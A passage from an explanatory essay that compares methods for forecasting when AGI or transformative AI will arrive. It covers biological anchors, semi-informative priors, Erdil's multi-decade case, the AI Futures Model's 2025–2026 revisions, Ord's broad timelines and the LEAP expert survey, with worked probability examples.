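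Davidson's overall estimate put 30% weight on each of these three versions and 10% on AGI being impossible, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

The method ignores how close AI already is to AGI and how fast it is improving. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI was still far less capable than AGI, but in 2026 it probably makes them too low. The calculation treats a year in which AI learns to complete day-long software projects the same as a year in the 1970s. Small changes in the definition of AGI also have little effect on the results, and the method cannot represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070.

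Another objection is that research proceeds in steps, so its chance of success changes from year to year. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances than the simpler model in the first decades. After that, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's, since by then only one step might remain.

### Biological anchors

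People have long forecast AI by comparing computers with brains. As Epoch AI recounts, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and used the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) developed a much more detailed version of this method to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

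Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. The estimate was a probability distribution over a huge range, based on several biological comparisons, or anchors. One low anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. A very high one is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Between them are estimates for training a model about as powerful as a human brain, which depend on how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. That could be seconds or years. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

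The second step was to estimate how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, allowing for higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The two estimates together give a distribution over dates:

P(affordable by year t) = P(computation required ≤ largest affordable training run in year t)

Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³, so effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 10¹². That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, until around 2042, or just under 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, until around 2032.

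Those two rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the model. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The forecast of spending and chip prices was fairly accurate. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold. Cotra based that prediction mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tests than on general abilities. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more room for improvement remained.

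Cotra's 2020 median was around 2050. By 2022, Cotra had moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. This was partly because Cotra had lowered the threshold from AI that could do almost all remote work to AI that could automate most AI research, reasoning that such systems could then develop the rest.

More recently, Cotra (2026) forecast narrower events in *Six milestones for AI automation*. Cotra expects that within a couple of years AI will be able to make at least some progress in AI research without human help, and that perhaps two years later, removing the AI would slow research more than removing all the people. Both thresholds are easier to reach than the one in the 2020 forecast, so these dates do not directly revise the 2020 median.

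With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model that includes AI speeding up research gives a date of 2030 for AGI. The retrospective takes this as a sign that the method was sound, because many forecasters now expect AGI around then. But this agreement is weak evidence, since AGI has not arrived and forecasters may all be wrong in the same direction. The corrected date shows how sensitive the model is to one input. Cotra's original distribution gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's typical median forecast, partly because it used fixed values for very uncertain growth rates.

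The choice of anchor mattered less than critics expected. According to the retrospective, the model's forecast barely changes if its only anchor is a brain-sized system that has to act for hours or days. The low anchor, the brain's training computation, has also been tested. In a 2025 interview with Patel, the AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu put it at roughly 10²⁴ operations and noted that AI models had recently passed it. Those models were not AGI, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

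Holden Karnofsky agreed with many criticisms of Cotra's work but still found it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it should set rough limits on dates instead of picking out one year. Even those limits could be wrong. The model estimates when someone could afford the training run, but AGI could come later because a developer would still have to complete the run successfully. It could also come much earlier if a new method needs far less computation.

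Newer models still include required computation but estimate it from what AI can already do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so that no help counts as zero. Going from a twofold speed-up to the twentyfold one that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder is then an increase from 1 to 19, or a little over four doublings. Using current abilities avoids comparing computers with brains, but it makes the forecast depend on recent trends again.

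### Erdil's case for a longer wait

AI could have enough computation and still lack abilities that most jobs require. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) makes this argument about the full automation of remote work. In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast for full automation was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within ten years.

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu suggested counting the major abilities AI had gained. Over the previous decade, it had learned to play complex games, use language, and reason about mathematics and code. That was roughly one big advance every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training computation. The abilities still missing might include acting independently for long periods and fully understanding images, sound and video. Besiroglu thought computation could grow only another 1,000- to 10,000-fold before data centres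 and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

The forecast then depends heavily on how many abilities are missing. Suppose each takes a thousandfold increase, and training computation grows fourfold a year from 2025 until it has risen about 3,000-fold, then 1.5-fold a year:

| Abilities still missing in 2025 | Increase in computation needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One | Thousandfold | 2030 |
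| Two | Millionfold | 2045 |
| Three | Billionfold | 2062 |

If AI lacks two abilities, the forecast would be the same year as Erdil's median. But if progress depends on time spent on research rather than on computation, gaining two abilities would take only six years. We can't tell from the historical record which one progress depends on, because time and computation increased together.

Patel replied that developers may already have built the hardest part. They turned language models into chatbots, and later into reasoning models, with a small amount of extra training, and might need only a similar amount to make them act independently. Besiroglu answered that such steps look easy only in hindsight, and that nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015, before large language models existed.

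Events since then have favoured Patel's side of this exchange. Besiroglu had said he would substantially update his views if AI could finish an unfamiliar new video game without guides to it in its training data. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, in 2027. Erdil had also pointed out in 2025 that reasoning models had never produced an interesting mathematical concept. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, which weakens the broader claim that it relies on knowledge instead of creativity, although solving a problem is not the same as inventing a useful concept.

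### Revenue, computing and feedback loops

Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow instead, as it did for internet companies after 2000, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. Each doubling would then take 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first took one year, seven doublings would take 26 years instead of seven.

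Revenue growth at AI companies has sped up so far. Their annual revenue of $100 billion in autumn 2026 would have to grow 200-fold to reach $20 trillion. At the recent 5.5-fold yearly growth, that would happen in late 2029. If growth instead slowed by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumes, it would take nearly 14 years, until about 2040, which is also Erdil's current median for full automation. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the wait could still be long even though growth has sped up. The timing depends mostly on whether growth slows.

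Erdil also argues that AI will need a lot of computing power to do all remote work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. Their advantage is smaller for abilities that evolution has had longer to refine, which is known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil therefore expects AI to become more important than human work only when the world's AI chips perform about 10²⁶ operations per second, around ten times as many as all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

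If that total triples every year until the end of 2028 and then grows 1.5-fold a year, it will reach Erdil's level in early 2043. But it will match the computing power of all human brains in 2037, and automating remote work may take less than that. This part of the argument makes immediate automation less plausible but does not rule out automation in the 2030s.

AI could speed up its own progress by improving its software. In 2025, Erdil estimated only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster over the next decade without a large increase in computing power. Erdil argued that researchers need computing power for experiments, that many improvements work only in large models, and that research would be about as hard to automate as other remote work, but admitted that none of these arguments was very strong.

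METR's findings at Anthropic have weakened this part of the case, especially because, as Mowshowitz notes, METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo argues in the debate with Erdil that automated researchers would soon fix remaining weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn. But Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout METR's study, so the results do not show how much progress better software could bring without more computing power, and Erdil's main objection is still untested.

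### Tasks and whole jobs

In 2025, Erdil expected AI to be able to book flights by the end of the year, but did not think this would replace travel agents, because booking takes up only part of their day. Most jobs have a similar gap between what benchmarks test and what the work requires.

AI has since closed part of the gap in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can complete very large software engineering projects when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Its author raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. However, companies can train AI most easily for this kind of project.

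The distinction between tasks and jobs has held up better. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and have released products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between well-defined tasks. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

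Still, a more capable system could also take over the work between tasks. Narayanan's argument is a good reason to expect a delay between automated coding and the automation of most jobs, but we cannot infer from it whether that delay will last three years or thirty years.

### What happens if AGI does not arrive soon

The methods differ in how quickly the yearly chance of AGI falls as time passes without it. The table shows the yearly chances each forecast implies. Because the forecasts use different thresholds, the change along each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

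| Forecast | Earlier yearly chance | Later yearly chance | Probability left for later dates or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, at the end of 2026 | 1.4% in 2027 | 1.0% in 2051 | 49% after 2100 |
| Davidson, 2021 | 0.5% until 2036 | 0.2% from 2037 to 2100 | 80% after 2100 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 5.2% from 2031 to 2040 | 2.2% from 2041 to 2050 | 40% after 2050 |
| Erdil, 2025 | 3.5% until 2035 | 3.3% from 2035 to 2045 | 50% after 2045 |

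Laplace's rule has a very long tail. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2100, someone who knew nothing else would estimate a median wait of another 145 years. In Davidson's version, the low starting chance pushes even more probability past 2100, and slower growth in research and computing reduces the yearly chance further.

In forecasts based on computation anchors, the chance that AGI arrives late depends on how fast developers can increase effective compute. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute increases tenfold in about a year. If computing grew only 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.25-fold, the same increase would take nearly four years. Underestimating the compute AGI requires by a factor of 100,000 would then delay the forecast date by 18 years, compared with five at the faster rate. If AGI requires more compute than anyone can ever afford, it will never arrive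 by this route.

Erdil's yearly chance of AGI hardly falls over the first 20 years, because he argues that AI still has several obstacles to overcome, not that progress will stop. If the yearly chance stayed at 3.3% after 2045, there would be only about an 8% chance that AGI had not arrived by 2100, far lower than under Laplace's rule. The yearly chance could even rise, since Erdil expects broad automation to speed up economic growth and pay for more chips, data and research. A forecaster can therefore agree with Erdil that AGI is probably decades away and still think it very likely this century.

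## How can one forecast cover both the near term and the long run?

Forecasters rely on measured trends for the next few years and on weaker evidence for later decades, but their probabilities for the two periods must be consistent. A common method is to describe several scenarios, give each a weight, estimate how likely a capability is to arrive by each date in each scenario, and take the weighted average. New evidence then changes the weights, which changes the probabilities for both periods.

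### A forecast built from two scenarios

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster considers two scenarios for AGI. In the fast one, recent trends continue and AI speeds up its own development. In the slow one, growth in computing slows and AI still lacks several important abilities. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Weight | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI by the end of 2040 |
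|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Slow | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Combined | 100% | 34% | 65% |

The combined figures are weighted averages:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%

The fast scenario contributes 28 of the 34 percentage points of probability up to 2030, while the slow one contributes 21 of the 31 points in the following decade. If the yearly chance in each scenario is constant within each period and stays the same after 2040, the median is spring 2029 in the fast scenario and late 2042 in the slow one. The combined median is early 2035, several years from the median of either scenario.

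Suppose some news is three times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one. The odds on the fast scenario go from 40:60 to 120:60, so its weight rises from 40% to 67%. The chance of AGI by 2030 becomes 50% and the chance by 2040 becomes 78%. Each probability moves by the change in weight multiplied by the gap between the two scenarios' probabilities for that date, which is 60 points for 2030 and 50 points for 2040. If both scenarios gave the same probability for 2100, the news would not change that figure.

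If news of faster recent progress raises the 2030 figure to 50%, the 2040 figure should rise too. Leaving it at 65% would put only 15 points between 2031 and 2040, out of the 50 still open at the end of 2030. The chance of AGI in the 2030s, if it had not come sooner, would then drop from 47% to 30%, which would mean that faster progress now makes AGI less likely in the next decade. With the proper update, that chance rises to 57%.

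If there is no such news and 2030 ends without AGI, the weights move the other way. The fast scenario gave this outcome a 30% chance and the slow one 90%, so the odds become 12:54 and the fast scenario's weight drops to 18%. The chance of arrival by 2040 is then

(65% − 34%) / (100% − 34%) = 47%.

The average yearly chance of AGI falls from 9.9% before 2031 to 6.1% in the following decade, but in the slow scenario, which now has 82% of the weight, it rises from 2.6% to 4.8%. The combined figure falls partly because, as under Laplace's rule, the years without AGI count against the more optimistic hypothesis.

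### Why revisions should average zero

A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise a probability already has a reason to raise it today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the news in the example has a 60% chance of appearing in the fast scenario and a 20% chance in the slow one. Its overall chance is 36%. If it appears, the probability of AGI by 2030 rises to 50%. If it does not, the fast scenario's weight falls to 25%, and so does the probability of AGI by 2030:

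0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 25% = 34%

The forecast is more likely to fall than to rise, but a rise would be larger. A series of small cuts is therefore not suspicious if a single piece of news could raise the forecast sharply. The rule applies only to probabilities, not to median years, which tend to move later simply because time passes.

If upward and downward revisions are about equally likely, three in a row will go the same way one time in four, and six in a row one time in 32. A short run in one direction therefore proves little, but a long one suggests that the forecaster reacts too weakly to each piece of evidence, perhaps out of reluctance to move far from a published number. A forecaster who notices this should make a larger revision now instead of waiting for the next report.

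### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model does the same thing with many simulated futures instead of two scenarios. Each simulation starts with a leading AI company's computing power and human workforce and projects how both will grow. Limits on chips, investment, energy or recruitment can slow that growth. People, AI agents and experiments produce better software, and each further gain takes more research than the last. The model multiplies training computation by software efficiency to get effective compute.

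The next step is to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The December 2025 version extends the trend in METR's time horizons to higher levels of effective compute. It sets the threshold where the curve reaches the length of task an automated coder would have to manage, using a guess for that length. It usually lets the curve bend upwards, because an AGI's time horizon might be infinite.

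The research feedback loop operates throughout. As AI takes over more coding, the company tests ideas sooner, effective compute grows faster, and the next AI can take over more of the work. Once coding is fully automated, further gains in coding matter less and less because experiments have to wait for computing power. Progress towards a superhuman AI researcher then depends largely on how good the AI's research taste already is and how quickly it improves.

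Beyond that point, the model tracks top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research skill to general ability very rough, so the forecasts for these later milestones deserve less trust than the forecast for the automated coder.

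How quickly those milestones follow depends on the strength of the loop. Imagine that research taste is the only thing still improving, and that each doubling of AI's boost to research takes b times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten of them take

(1 − b¹⁰) / (1 − b) months.

That is just over three months if b is 0.7 and 26 months if b is 1.2. The team's earlier model, built for its *AI 2027* scenario, used about 0.7. In the December version, b was 1.2 in the median case but below 1 in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power, which this formula leaves out, would shorten all these times.

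Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so the authors choose a range for each one. The program draws a value from every range, runs the simulation and repeats the process many times, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. The model's cumulative probability for a given date is the share of simulations in which an automated coder has arrived by then. In some runs the threshold is close and AI reaches it while inputs are still growing fast, but in others input growth slows first, which can delay arrival by decades. The same set of simulations can therefore give probabilities for both 2028 and 2060, although the authors expect the model to become less realistic the further ahead it simulates.

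The draws are also linked, so simulations in which coding improves quickly tend to have fast-improving research taste too. Early arrival therefore usually goes with rapid progress afterwards. Kokotajlo doubts this, because if the thresholds take decades to reach, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, and progress from that point could be extremely fast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's output. In December, Lifland moved the median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

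### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

With every parameter at its median, the *AI 2027* model put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger threshold than the automated coder, in January 2027, while the December version put it in December 2031. Hardly any of this delay came from new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from correcting the old model, which had overestimated how much research would speed up before coding was fully automated because it ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. Changes to other parameters, mostly those governing time horizons, added the remaining year.

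After that the dates moved earlier.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for an automated coder | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in measured time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and revenue |

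Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's larger task set, added three newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady exponential, the lower threshold is 1.6 doublings closer, or about six months at his new rate. Roughly a third of Kokotajlo's shift may therefore have come from his changed judgement about the threshold rather than from the measured trend.

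In August the forecasters added two other ways to locate the threshold, because they did not know what time horizon an automated coder would need or how sharply the trend would bend. One uses AI companies' revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they trust most, uses how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up for August 2026. If the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, AI would reach the twentyfold speed-up of an automated coder in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because the loop shortens the doubling time along the way.

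All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share one model and differ only in how they set the effective compute an automated coder needs. The AI Futures Project also admits that its members may have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their existing views.

The speed-up is hard to measure, too. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up. If the other two numbers stay the same, starting at 1.2 moves the date from May 2028 to spring 2029, while starting at four moves it to September 2027.

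The three authors' August ranges for an automated coder show where a shared model leaves room for disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 10% points are within five months of each other, but their 90% points are forty years apart. Everyone using the model agreed that coding might be automated very soon, but they disagreed about how long it could take if current trends fail, and recent data can do little to settle that. Halstead thought even the model put too little probability on late dates, and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

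### Keeping only the simulations that fit

In November the authors could compare the model with METR's new estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the historical rate.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, the team set up the model to roughly reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario and found that AI's contribution in that run reached 1.7 in about April 2027. By that one measure, reality in early November 2026 was about five months ahead of the scenario.

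Lifland and colleagues then kept the model and its parameter ranges but threw out every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This is the most extreme form of the update in the two-scenario example, because a simulation that doesn't match the observation loses all its weight. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

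The date moved later when the authors also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 means that the extra speed grew 3.5-fold in six months, but the simulations selected on November alone had typically grown faster still. The authors compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
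| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up gained per capabilities-index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from AI, which partly explains their later dates. But the staff reports may be too optimistic.

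All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August post puts Kokotajlo's chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 23%. If that figure has since risen to 65%, Kokotajlo treated the new evidence as about six times more likely if such AI arrives by then than if it doesn't.

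The filter's weakness is that it bases the November result on a small and unusual share of the simulations. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so the model may be missing a scenario.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the model's structure is right, and thinks a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance of occurring if the structure is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. After the forecaster observes that speed-up, the probability that the structure is wrong rises from 10% to 53%. Filtering cannot produce this update, because it only selects among simulations that share the same equations. The overall forecasts seem to include an informal allowance for this problem, as they are less extreme than the filtered median of February 2027.

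The observation is also uncertain. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6, and matching the lower figure would keep a very different set of simulations.

### Were the revisions too slow?

The three revisions of 2026 all moved the dates earlier, which is unremarkable on its own and followed a large move in the other direction in 2025. The December forecast contains a better sign of slow updating. In it, Kokotajlo mentioned having private information that pointed to earlier dates, planned to return to it within three months, and expected the next revision to shorten his timelines. Revisions should average zero, so the December numbers should already have included the change he expected.

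Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. He argues that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. The complaint is only partly fair, because companies have reasons to exaggerate and METR had seen internal data that outsiders could not check. A careful forecaster could reasonably update more on METR's report than on the companies' own statements.

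Mowshowitz also thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Criticisms of the model

In January 2026, METR criticised the model for being highly sensitive to how much faster than exponentially time horizons grow, on which there is little data. Kokotajlo's own tests confirmed this sensitivity: replacing faster-than-exponential growth with plain exponential growth moved the date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. The plain exponential gave 2030 when it used the four-month doubling time seen since 2024, so two defensible readings of the same chart differed by four years.

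METR also questioned what a very long horizon would mean, because most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project without help, or it might need as much feedback from a manager as the person would. METR's tasks involve no interaction with people, so they cannot show which is true. The August methods make the model depend less on this question, but they rely on speed-ups that are harder to measure.

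Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work inside OpenAI and Google raises a different problem for the time-horizon method. Naam infers from four months of OpenAI's data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, which would make the model's dates too early. A constant gap would do limited harm, because requiring a longer benchmark horizon could correct for it.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal made a more basic objection to the *AI 2027* model, arguing that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or pass tests against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that the project never asked people to trust the model completely and uses other evidence itself. The newer model has fewer known errors, but only some of its parameters are based on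 data, and the rest are still guesses. It failed its first clear test by predicting too small a speed-up for November 2026. That result weakens the case of critics who expected the model to forecast progress that was too fast, but it gives no reason to think the model is reliable.

The forecasters looked for what went wrong in both the model's parameter values and its structure. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, but they infer that each additional point on the capabilities index must recently have brought a larger increase in AI's boost to research than earlier points did. In the typical filtered simulation, AI's research taste already matches a median researcher's in September 2026, so the model may also have underestimated how good AI's judgement had become.

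Kokotajlo's reasoning in December is an example of another possible mistake. He thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because companies had started scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base in 2024 and could not keep increasing it at the same pace. The slowdown had not come by November 2026.

The parts of the model affect different horizons, so it matters which part failed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will automate research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback loop into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. METR's findings suggest that AI supplies much more labour for a given level of ability than Davidson had thought. They provide less evidence about how much that labour can achieve without more computing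 power.

Progress at Anthropic sped up even though growth in training computation did not, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing also accelerates. Davidson finds a milder limit more plausible, in which a shortage of computing caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR's findings do not test that. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so improving them would require ever larger training runs. Davidson has therefore shifted strongly towards expecting early automation of research but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. A forecaster could accept the Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher and still expect superintelligence to come years later.

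### Broad distributions and early plans

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability for when transformative AI will come over a very wide range of dates. One reason is that well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about the date for years, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. The other is that many of those people have wide distributions themselves.

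Ord's main example was Kokotajlo, who is widely known for expecting AI to arrive early. At the time, Kokotajlo's distribution for top-expert-dominating AI peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Most people would take "four years" to mean three to five years, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

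Ord forecast when AI would be able to take over the world if it were misaligned and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He suggested that averaging the distributions Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable approach. This works like the two-scenario method, except that each distribution comes from a forecaster instead of a scenario.

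Naming a single year also invites people to call the forecast a failure when the year passes. Ord expected this to happen to *AI 2027*, even though the AI Futures Project, which published it, had already had to correct the impression that it was sure of the date. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* states that the group could not confidently predict a specific year when it published the scenario, and still cannot.

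Events since March have weakened one of Ord's reasons more than the other. Kokotajlo's August interval for an automated coder, an easier threshold, was only about three years wide, so he is now a weaker example of a forecaster with a broad distribution. But Lifland's was over forty years wide, and Erdil's median for full automation has moved only from 2045, the date Ord cited, to 2040 in a November 2026 debate. Persistent disagreement supports starting with a wide distribution, but the forecasters' weights need not stay equal as evidence comes in.

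Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, since that is when the world would be least ready. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and planned as if it will come early. Founding a research field, training students or writing a book can take five years or more to produce results, but Ord gave transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of coming within five years. If it arrives in 2035 instead, different companies and governments may be in charge, and plans tailored to the current ones may be useless.

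Someone can accept the broad distribution and still think that most people should plan for early arrival, because the choice depends on how much good the work does in each case as well as on the probabilities. If there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, work that helps only if arrival is that early is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good as work that helps only if arrival is later. With a 50% chance, it only has to do more good than the other work. Early arrival leaves fewer people time to help, so each of them may matter more.

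Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, applies this reasoning after METR's report. He suggests that the median forecast for superintelligence is now perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and argues that avoiding catastrophe may in many cases require a pause or a much slower pace within six to twelve months. He says most people in AI safety without technical jobs are not doing work likely to help that soon. He wants them to press AI companies and the Californian government for a slowdown, or to lobby in Washington if a much more serious incident occurs. He adds that technical researchers outside the companies could develop the measurements needed for a pause, and that some people should work on aligning the first automated researchers in case there is no pause.

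The case for focusing on the near term is weaker when it means postponing projects that grow over time, because people who postpone them lose more than the years of delay. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members.

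## What probabilities do forecasters give for each horizon today?

In November 2026, prominent forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would outperform human experts at nearly everything ranged from one in three within a year to 10–20% within three years. Six months earlier, a large expert panel's answers had implied only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Differences in definitions and conditions explain part of this gap. Timing also matters, because the panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic and before AI solved most of the mathematical problems whose solutions changed forecasters' minds in the autumn.

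### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, and reports their forecasts separately. The panel's most detailed AGI forecast comes from its eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and is reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

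The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that a company keeps for its own use does not count. A footnote in the institute's post instead describes a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version raises the human standard but drops the cost limit and the need to cover every occupation.

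Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI, as defined, exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. A vote gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it makes the forecast depend on the panellists' opinions as well as on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045.

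LEAP's first wave asked respondents what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, and the original report wrongly treated their answers as probabilities. As a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains, a respondent who expects 30% of panellists to choose the slow scenario answers 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. According to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complex. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings still held. Wave 8 avoids this error by asking for the probability of a majority vote.

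### From 2050 to 2057

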